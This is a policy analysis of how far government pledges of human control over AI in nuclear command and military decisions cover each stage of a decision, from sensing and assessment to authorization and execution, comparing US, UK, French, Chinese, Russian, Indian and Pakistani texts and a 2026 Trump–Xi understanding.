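# Which Stages of a Decision Do Pledges of Human Control over AI Cover?

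## The stages of a decision and the words for human control

Pledges of human control over artificial intelligence (AI) are public commitments that people will keep control of decisions that involve machines. Governments and UN bodies have made them about nuclear weapons, the use of force more generally, and civilian decisions such as who receives a welfare benefit. Some are law, but many are statements that courts could not enforce. The principle is widespread for nuclear weapons, and *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a US research group, lists statements by China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the factsheet, states have no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

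An order to launch a missile or stop a payment comes after several stages of work, such as gathering data, interpreting them and drawing up options. A promise that a person will make "the decision" might cover all of these stages or only the final order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) points out that people often portray nuclear use as one dramatic act by a head of state, when it is meant to come at the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not spelled out which actions in that process must stay in human hands.

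### Five stages

Comparing the pledges requires a fixed set of stages:

- Sensing: people or machines collect data and detect signals. A satellite registers a heat source.
- Assessment: someone or something interprets the data, for instance by classing the heat source as an attack, or an applicant as a high risk.
- Option generation: someone or something draws up, ranks or recommends possible responses.
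- Authorization: a person with authority approves one option.
- Execution: people or machines carry out the authorized decision. Several pledges name this step separately.

Sensing, assessment and option generation together make up the upstream stages.

The scheme adapts a model from research on automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the functions a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so knowing that a system "uses AI" reveals little about which functions are automated, or how far. The model's "decision and action selection" includes both drawing up the options and choosing among them. Anyone reading pledges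 needs to separate these two steps, because a government can promise that a person will choose without saying who draws up the options.

The Pentagon divides the work differently again, into five functions that Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state receives warning, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. "Situation monitoring" covers sensing and assessment, "planning" is option generation, "decision-making" covers authorization and the consultation before it, and "force direction" is roughly execution. The fifth function, "force management", covers training and upkeep and is not part of any single decision. Cortino and Murphy expect all these functions to blur together in a crisis, when time is short and the information conflicts.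 The five stages have the same weakness, so they are more useful for interpreting a pledge than for describing a command post under pressure.

### A missile warning and a benefit claim

Two invented cases show the stages at work. The first borrows from published US procedure.

In the sensing stage, a satellite might register a hot plume over an ocean while a radar picks up a faint track nearby. Much of this stage is already automatic. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe US warning systems that generate an alert once the data pass a preset threshold and two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. AI could merge the satellite and radar data and filter out noise.

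Next, someone has to determine whether the track is an attack, a space launch or a fault. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how staff check the automated displays by speaking with the sensor sites. The assessment then depends partly on sensor data and partly on the judgment of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command. AI could classify the object and estimate the probability of an attack.

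The President receives the assessment and possible responses over an emergency conference. Planners drew up most of these responses long before the plume appeared, by selecting targets and matching weapons to them. Option generation therefore happens both in advance and during the emergency, and AI could advise both times. Saltini and colleagues expect software to recommend courses of action within moments and keep re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrives. Only the President can authorize a strike. If the President does so, software can compose the authenticated order, and crews carry it out.

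All of this may have to happen within a few minutes if the President wants to respond before the missile lands. The President's approval in this story is real, but almost everything the President knows has come through stages where a machine could have done the work.

In the second case, a claimant loses a warehouse job and applies for housing support. The agency's software pulls payroll, bank and address records (sensing). The employer has filed a month's wages late, so the records show income in a month when the claimant earned nothing. A risk model compares the records with the application and scores the claim as probable fraud (assessment). The case system gives the options of paying, asking for documents or suspending payment, and puts suspension at the top (option generation). An officer with a full queue reads the score and recommendation and approves the suspension (authorization).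 The payment stops and a letter goes out, both automatically (execution).

Software alone handled four of the five stages, all except authorization. When it recommended suspension, it served as a decision-support system, which informs or advises the person who formally makes the decision. The agency could truthfully say that a person decides every claim, but the error came from the payroll file, which the officer never saw. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can test how often people in the officer's position catch such mistakes.

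No one can appeal a mistaken launch. The claimant can appeal a mistaken decision, but the agency may repeat the same error across thousands of files before anyone notices the pattern.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common shorthand for human control places a person in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

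An older scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank draws the boundaries more sharply. In the revised version that PetroWiki reproduces, the computer at level 5 chooses an action and performs it if a human approves. At level 6 it performs the action unless a human disapproves. If the person is asleep, confused or too slow, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. At level 7 it acts and informs the human afterwards, and at level 8 it does everything autonomously.

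The lower half of the scale matters more for the pledges. At level 2, a person asks the computer for options and picks one. At level 4, the computer lists options and proposes one, and at level 5 it proposes a single action for the person to accept or refuse. A human authorizes the action at all three levels, so there is a human in the loop, but the computer does almost all the work of generating options.

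The phrase "human in the loop" is also incomplete without a named act. In the missile case, a person is in the loop for the launch but not for the first alert.

*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the US military's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it. A promise of "no autonomous weapons" may therefore be incompatible with a promise of "human supervision", even if both sound like human control.

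### Control, judgment, involvement, oversight, responsibility

Most pledges use one or more of these five words, often as if they were interchangeable. They ask different things of the benefit officer.

Control is power over what the system does. A 2024 report by the UN secretary-general on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarize, lists the abilities that states think people need: to limit the tasks, targets, duration and area of an operation, to change its objectives, and to interrupt or deactivate the system. An officer with control in this sense could halt the suspension and perhaps change the threshold that triggered it.

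Judgment happens in a person's head. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced the 2012 one, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment when deciding to switch a weapon on, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The officer exercises judgment only by looking at the claim and forming a view of it. An officer can have full power to stop a suspension but no time to judge whether to stop it.

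Of the words used for human control, "involvement" is the least demanding, since even a person who only clicks "approve" is involved. The British government holds that the right kind of human involvement in autonomous weapons varies with the capability, the environment and the context of use, which leaves much to the discretion of whoever deploys the system.

Oversight means watching a decision with the authority to intervene, or reviewing it afterwards. A supervisor who reviews a sample of last month's suspensions exercises oversight without intervening in any live decision. Pakistan's proposals for regulating autonomous weapons use the word in this institutional sense, alongside investigation and redress.

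Responsibility determines who answers for the result, and it may not require that person to do anything when the decision is made. The officer can be responsible for a suspension that nobody in that position could have checked. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a bad design choice, especially where society still holds them responsible for what the system does. A government could therefore meet the wording of a pledge of "human responsibility" even if the responsible person did nothing until an inquiry was held.

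States know that the terms for human control are imprecise, but they disagree about how to respond. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law has no clear definition of it. The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but prefers the term "judgment" for conventional ones. Su and colleagues note that different countries may equate human control with a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or some other arrangement.

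### What legal force a pledge can have

A carefully worded pledge may oblige nobody. The texts fall into seven kinds.

| Kind of pledge | Whom it obliges in law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join it | None yet requires a human in the loop for nuclear weapons |
| Statute | Whomever the text addresses, within one country | Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 |
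| Statement of policy | As a rule nobody; a later government can replace it | US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 |
| Ministry directive | The ministry's own bodies and staff | The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Political declaration | Nobody; endorsing states take on a political commitment | The US-led declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI |
| General Assembly resolution | As a rule nobody; it makes recommendations to states | Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain |
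| Leaders' oral understanding | As a rule nobody | The account of the Trump–Xi meeting of November 2026 |

A document's legal label can be a poor guide to its force. Section 1638 is a statute, but in it Congress enacted a "policy of the United States" that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain principles, among them positive human action in executing the President's nuclear decisions. The word "should" would make it hard to sue over a violation. The directive on autonomy in weapon systems is firmer but narrower. It binds the whole Department of Defense and nobody else, and it applies only to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets could fall outside it.

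Nobody can check the wording of an oral understanding, which is also a problem. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave three versions of the Trump–Xi agreement in a television interview. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could cover much earlier stages of a decision, while the last need cover only the moment of launch.

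"Binding a stage" can mean that a text's wording covers the stage or that the text imposes a legal obligation. A text can do one without the other. Section 1638 has the form of law, but its clause on human action covers only execution. A working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022 uses the phrase "informing and executing", which also covers what comes before execution, but the paper has no legal force.

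### Coding the texts

For every pledge, we ask which act it names, who is to perform that act (the President, a commander, or any human), and what legal force the pledge has. We use the answers to give each of the five stages one of four marks. As an example, we invented this rule for the benefit agency: "An official must approve each suspension and give reasons for it. This rule does not apply to the automatic collection of records."

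| Stage | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Excluded | The rule expressly places it outside |
| Assessment | Implied | An official cannot give reasons without a view of what the records mean |
| Option generation | Silent | Nothing in the rule concerns who drew up the choices |
| Authorization | Named | "Approve each suspension" |
| Execution | Silent | Software may stop the payment and send the letter |

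A silent mark at a stage where AI may act or advise is a scope gap.

"Implied" is the mark most open to dispute. A pledge gets it only if its text contains more than the word "approve" or "decide", such as a duty to give reasons or to review evidence. One could argue that any promise of human approval implies human assessment, because nobody truly approves what they do not understand. That may be good ethics, but reading pledges this way would make every one of them cover nearly everything, and the marks would no longer reflect differences in wording.

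The meaning of a main clause depends on how its terms are defined. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new US directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary defines an operator as "a person", so the change is not the retreat it appears to be.

The wording of a pledge can show what a government has said it will keep under human control. It cannot show what the government does, and silence is poor evidence even of what it intends. An early draft of the 2023 political declaration contained a sentence on human control over nuclear use, but the final text does not. The omission need not mean that any state favored automated launch. Su and colleagues trace it to officials from states without nuclear weapons, who worried that the sentence might legitimize human decisions to use them.

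Experts who study the systems themselves interpret the evidence differently. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that the US was already integrating cutting-edge AI into its NC3. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought AI was almost certain to spread through neighboring systems. Much of the relevant detail is classified, and the text of a pledge cannot show which assessment is right.

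## What the nuclear-armed states have pledged

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed that the main nuclear powers promise that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The proposed promise mentions only authorization, and the commission expected AI to take over much of the work that comes before it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes the commission's account of targeting, in which data pass from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. The commission predicted that AI "will help automate some of the intermediate stages". The two statements are compatible because a person can authorize every strike on the basis of work that machines did.

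Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised or endorsed some form of human control. Most of their wording covers little more of the earlier stages of a decision than the commission's does, but one formula covers more.

### The formula of 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States have pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on nuclear use. They made the pledge in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

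The word "informing" extends the pledge to the stages before the decision. A leader's decision depends on the signal a satellite picked up, a finding that the signal is an attack, and a list of possible responses. All of these inform the decision, so sensing, assessment and option generation are each marked "implied". The word "executing" refers explicitly to the last stage.

The three governments' promise covers the actions that inform the decision and the actions that carry it out, but it only assumes that a human makes the decision itself. Nobody would seriously argue that this leaves room for a machine to decide. Even so, authorization is marked only as "implied" here, while several much less substantial pledges name it.

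The paper requires "control and involvement," which combines a demanding term with the least demanding one. A state that kept a person involved but gave that person no power over the system would therefore not meet the requirement.

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, point to another paragraph of the working paper, one that doesn't mention AI but concerns procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. They think both paragraphs suggest some self-restraint in bringing AI into NC3. But a government that wanted AI in early warning could also quote the paragraph on time in its own favor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that AI could give decision-makers more time by processing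 large volumes of satellite and radar data.

The working paper has no legal force. France referred to it in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference. The Blueprint for Action, the non-binding outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, contains the same formula. Su and colleagues count more than 60 countries that endorsed the blueprint, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

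### Which actions are "critical"?

The formula covers only "critical" actions. In October 2025, Su and colleagues reported that no state, nuclear-armed or not, had fully explained which actions those are. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce the principle.

Each government can therefore decide for itself which steps are critical. Suppose that software merges satellite and radar data and reports a probable attack, and that an officer then phones the radar site to confirm. One government could treat the merging as critical, since everything later depends on it, and assign a person to that step. Another could treat only the phone call as critical. Both would keep their pledges, but in the second country the officer would have seen the software's report before making the call.

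Which actions count as critical should also depend on how fast a state plans to respond. If a government wants the option of launching its missiles before incoming warheads land, its assessment of the warning is as critical as any other step, because no explosion will have confirmed the attack. A government that plans to wait for an explosion can treat that assessment as one input among several. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning. Su and colleagues note that outside observers believe Russia has a similar posture, and that US officials think China may be pursuing one. A single list of critical actions might not suit all of these states, even if they negotiated in good faith.

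The word has a legitimate purpose. Without a limit like this, the formula would cover the calibration of every sensor and the routing of every message, and a human at each step could add delay without adding safety. But outsiders can't tell how high the threshold is as long as governments keep their lists private or have none.

### How the American wording changed

The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 made the formula national policy. The government promised a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin and end nuclear use. "In the loop" is stricter than "control and involvement", because a person must approve before the system acts. This requirement is easier to apply to execution than to information. A crew can approve a launch step, but it is less clear what approving a sensor reading would involve. It may mean that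 someone has to release each assessment before it goes further up the chain of command. That person could be a general or a junior operator, since the review specifies only "a human".

In May 2026 the Trump administration restated the policy in its national report for the NPT conference, promising that a human will always be "in the loop" for both "informing and executing" the President's decisions about nuclear use. The report omits the earlier policy's phrase "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new pledge as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy. In a statement to the conference, the United States presented the report as part of its record of transparency and mentioned that its delegation had discussed it at a voluntary side event.

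The omission of "critical" probably does not extend the promise to everything that informs the President. Taken literally, a promise that wide would require a person in the loop for every reading that contributes to a warning. Much of the sensing in US missile warning is already automatic, and nobody approves each reading, so the administration would have made a promise it was already breaking.

The new sentence could also be weaker than the old one, which required a human for "all actions" that counted as critical. The 2026 version requires "a human" for informing the President, so a single officer who reads the final assessment aloud might be enough.

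The promise covers the same stages under either reading, because both verbs are still there. If the omission has any effect, it changes how often a human must take part within those stages, and it probably loosens the promise rather than tightens it. A drafter may also simply have been shortening a clumsy phrase.

### Section 1638

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly US defense law (the National Defense Authorization Act), opens with a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion and creates no duty. Congress thought AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient, and improve models of how the weapons function. It also urged "particular care" to keep AI from exposing the most critical strategic assets to compromise.

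Under the statement of policy, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions on nuclear use.

"Positive" means that someone must act, so a system that goes ahead unless a person objects would violate the principle. "In execution" limits the requirement to what happens after the President has decided. Validating messages belongs to the same stage, because crews must check that an order is genuine before they obey it. The policy doesn't address how the President reaches the decision, so it leaves out earlier stages such as early warning and planning, two areas where Congress had just recommended using AI.

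The advocacy group Encode interpreted the law more generously. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes a policy that allows AI in early warning and communications and keeps "final authorization" under human control. The description of early warning and communications is fair. But Congress took the President's authorization for granted, and the human actions it asked for come after that authorization.

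Congress can write much firmer rules for nuclear weapons than Section 1638. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every defense act since fiscal year 2017 has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and the 2026 act moved that minimum into the permanent US Code. Compliance can be checked by counting missiles, whereas it would be hard to establish that AI had "compromised" a principle. In 2023 members of Congress also introduced a bill to ban using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, a ban that Section 1638 does not include.

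Later defense acts do not seem to have changed this wording so far. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Many speed up adoption, others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies, and one creates a steering committee of senior officials on future AI. Congress did amend the 2025 act's plan for high-performance computing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1638 has no end date, so it remains US policy unless Congress repeals or replaces it.

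The 2027 act could still change that. The Arms Control Association reported new Senate language in July (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had passed its bill but only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's, so neither was law. That month the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to add robust limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

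### A prohibition and its repeal

For a time, the United States also had a prohibition that covered the stages before a decision. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI to "remove a human 'in the loop' for actions critical to informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions. Unlike the posture review, the framework was an order to departments.

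The order applied only to uses of AI with the "intent or purpose" of removing the human, so it might not have covered a system that made the human redundant as a side effect. It also left "critical" undefined, and nobody could enforce it in court.

Elsewhere, though, the framework set practical duties for the assessment stage, which the national pledges do not. Agencies had to warn readers when the intelligence analysis they circulated was based solely on AI output. For "high-impact" uses, they had to test a system in a realistic context, train its operators in how it fails, and develop ways to reduce automation bias. A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Using AI to classify a radar track as an incoming missile would easily have met that definition.

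On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaces the 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and rescinds it "and associated guidance". The Biden administration had issued the framework to fulfill a section of the 2024 memorandum, so Trump almost certainly rescinded the framework too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* also discusses the two documents together and points to the framework's prohibited uses. The White House explained in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

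The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition, so the standard is lower than the one in the previous month's national report. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due within 90 days, and either could contain a nuclear rule.

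The administration has not withdrawn its May 2026 promise, but it has removed the public instruction that turned a similar promise into duties for agencies. The United States' public position on informing the President is again only a statement of policy.

### Control over the weapons

Britain and China have both made pledges about the weapons themselves, which are harder to assign to stages than pledges about decisions.

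In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the British government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The pledge is unusually specific in requiring control by ministers, rather than by an operator or even a general. Control over a weapon includes the power to release it or hold it back, so both authorization and execution are "implied". But ministers can have full political control of a missile while software interprets the warning and ranks the targets, and the "regardless" clause suggests that the government wanted to keep that option open. The joint working paper, which Britain submitted within weeks of the strategy, therefore adds a good deal to it.

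China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It also assigns "ultimate responsibility" to human beings. The stated purpose covers a weapon that acts without an order, but not an order that a leader gives because of a false warning, since that order is authorized. Assigning "ultimate" responsibility to humans does little to prevent such an order, because a leader can bear that responsibility without having checked anything. As with Britain, human control over authorization and execution is "implied", and the white paper doesn't address the upstream stages.

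The sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and the word "relevant" lets China decide which systems are included. China has been more explicit once, in 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers authorization but not the earlier stages of the decision.

Two governments could also promise human control over "NC3" and mean different things by it, which makes these promises harder to compare. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American term is much broader.

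### Russia

In its 2024 reply to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control over the operation of weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the decision to use force. The reply concerns weapons in general. It covers authorization and execution, but not the source of the decision-maker's information.

Russia's national report for the 2026 NPT conference is about nuclear weapons specifically, and its wording is much looser. Russia claims to ensure that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. No other pledge is as broad, since "the field of nuclear weapons" could include everything from radar maintenance to launch. The pledge also gives very little information, because a role can be decisive in the field as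 a whole without being decisive in any particular step.

The word "judgment" is some reason to mark assessment as "implied", since a person has to form a view of a situation to judge it. This mark is the most doubtful, because it depends on a single word in an unofficial machine translation, and a leader could just as well exercise judgment only when approving a strike.

In its UN reply, Russia rejected "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as too undefined for international agreements. Its own national report then used both "involvement" and "judgment". That isn't strictly a contradiction, since a national report is not an agreement, but it suggests that Russia accepts undefined terms as long as it gets to interpret them.

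### India and Pakistan

In February 2026 the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The pledge covers the decision to authorize their use. Its wording, "regarding nuclear weapons", is broader than "to use nuclear weapons" and might also include decisions to raise the alert level or move warheads.

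Under India's published command structure, only a political council can authorize nuclear use, while a separate executive council provides inputs for its decision, according to Su and colleagues. Misri's promise clearly applies to the political council, but its wording leaves open whether software may write the executive council's inputs.

In its reply to the UN, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supports that principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan is endorsing other countries' promises more than making its own, and the principle covers only authorization. Pakistan's commitment on the earlier stages comes entirely from the Blueprint for Action, whose wording includes "informing and executing".

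The earlier stages may matter more in South Asia than anywhere else because decision times there are so short. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistani nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its response. If it did, software could classify a missile as nuclear or conventional before anyone began to consider an "employment decision".

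### Israel and North Korea

Neither Israel nor North Korea had taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons when Su and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2025. Su and colleagues put Russia and India in the same group, but both have since made the statements described above. The Arms Control Association listed no pledge from Israel or North Korea in July 2026.

Israel has made no such pledge because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and promising to keep them under human control would admit that it has them.

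North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use and requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" could describe either a standing order to officers or a machine, so the law doesn't prove that the strike would be automated. But the provision is hard to reconcile with any promise that a leader will consider each decision.

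### The marks compared

| Pledge and its force | Sensing | Assessment | Option generation | Authorization | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, working paper, 2022 (political commitment) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| UK, AI strategy, 2022 (policy) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Implied | Implied |
| US, Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 (policy of the previous government) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
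| US, framework, 2024 (order to agencies, almost certainly rescinded) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| US, section 1638 (policy set by statute) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Implied | Named |
| US, national report, 2026 (policy) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| Russia, reply to the UN, 2024 (policy) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Named |
| Russia, national report, 2026 (policy) | Silent | Implied | Silent | Implied | Silent |
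| China, white paper, 2025 (policy) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Implied | Implied |
| India, statement, 2026 (policy) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |
| Pakistan, reply to the UN (policy) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |

Every pledge that covers all three upstream stages derives from the 2022 working paper, which does not define "critical". That word explicitly limits what these pledges cover, except in the US report of 2026, where it probably still limits the pledge in practice. The one statute in the table does not mention any of the three stages.

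### What officials want AI to do

When governments discuss AI in nuclear forces, they mostly discuss the stages where the pledges are weakest. Su and colleagues group existing and potential uses into strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Warning consists of sensing and assessment, while targeting and decision support mostly involve generating options.

American officials have been the most open about their hopes for AI. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces publicly argued for "advanced AI and robust data analytics". Two months later, section 1638 became law and included language favorable to AI in early warning and planning. Officially, planning is still a human process in which military commands nominate, vet and select targets and the secretary of defense approves the plans. Congress hopes AI will make that process "more efficient", but did not distinguish between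 using it to format documents and using it to propose targets.

The plans don't necessarily violate the American promise of a human in the loop for "informing" the President, because an officer could review each machine assessment before passing it on. The value of that review would depend on how much time the officer has and whether the officer can see the raw data or only the software's conclusion. None of the American texts specifies either.

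British officials have disclosed less. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in NC3, the Ministry of Defence replied that research was underway to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in sensitive applications, without confirming or ruling out any particular use.

In December 2024 Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, gave two reasons in an interview why humans still make the decision to use nuclear weapons. He argued that replacing them was "currently impractical" because even the AI his forces were introducing for some routine operations had not yet been "fully studied and worked out". He also stressed that weapons of such power need "constant human attention". The first reason is a judgment about the technology of 2024 and gets weaker as AI improves, but the second would hold however good the software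 became.

China's government has not publicly linked AI to its warning system. Su and colleagues describe a growing Chinese network of satellites and radars, whose data probably come together at joint command posts. They found no direct link between AI and the network's role in launching on warning, although several nuclear-armed states have explored using AI in early warning. If China did add AI to its warning system, nothing in the 2025 white paper would prohibit it.

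## Bilateral and UN texts on nuclear command and military AI

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment covers only authorization, so it would not prohibit the use of AI at other stages of the decision.

The Lima statement also does not specify which human has control. It could be a head of state or an officer with delegated authority. Because the two leaders only promised to "maintain" control, neither government had to change anything to comply.

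The statement's main advantage is that China and the United States both endorse the same wording. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) quotes it as a joint affirmation by the two countries. If the statement had also covered warning and planning, negotiators would have had to agree on what belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a term the two countries use differently.

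### Three versions of the Shenzhen understanding

If Treasury Secretary Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi covered more than nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. The table codes the three versions from the interview AsiaOne reported. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

| Bessent's wording | Sensing | Assessment | Option generation | Authorization | Execution |
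|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Silent | Implied | Implied | Named | Silent |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Implied | Named |
| No "major military operation" launched "without a human being involved" | Silent | Silent | Silent | Implied | Named |

The "any military decisions" version is oddly structured, since the machine makes the decision and a human is involved in it. Taken literally, it covers everything that software decides for a military, including whether a radar track is hostile and which target should rank first. That is why assessment and option generation are marked "implied", but the marks are generous, because if a "military decision" is only an order to act, this version covers no more than the Lima statement did.

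The scope of the ban on "autonomous" action depends on how "autonomous" is defined, and the United States and China have defined it differently. Under the Pentagon's definition, a system would still be autonomous with a human on the loop, meaning someone who supervises it and can intervene. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed in 2018 that autonomy means the absence of human intervention during the whole execution of a task. Under that definition, a single intervention might make a system non-autonomous.

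The "launched" version is the easiest to satisfy, because a crew member who turns a key is involved in a launch even if software chose the target and wrote the order.

Two of the three versions apply only to "major" actions or operations. A nuclear strike certainly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a single drone strike or the interception of an aircraft does. Neither government has published a threshold.

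The newer understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima one but requires less of the people in charge of them. Xi and Biden promised "control", while Bessent twice used the word "involved". Nothing suggests that either government intends the newer understanding to replace the older one for nuclear weapons. The American promise of May 2026 to keep a human in the loop is stricter than both.

It is hard to know which version is closest to what the leaders agreed. Bessent heads the Treasury, not the Pentagon, and may have paraphrased one clause three times. There is slightly more support for the narrowest version, because he introduced it with the words "it says that both sides agree", as if recalling a document. But in a live interview, that could easily be a turn of phrase.

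### What the two governments have published

No joint text of the understanding appears to be public. The official Chinese account in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view and mentions no agreement on military AI.

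Yang and Wang (2026) gave a fuller account in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). The only new joint decision they reported was to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". They also wrote that the leaders exchanged views on other international and regional issues, so an understanding on military AI could have come up but been left out of the official summary. Still, an agreement that one side calls a major achievement and the other leaves out probably has little precise content.

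The White House fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), is one government's account, not an agreed text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders' next chance to publish something is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

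Xi's sentence is too general for the five marks because it specifies no decision, system or person and applies to chatbots as much as to missiles. In one sense, a model is "under human control" if an engineer can switch it off, whatever it does in the meantime.

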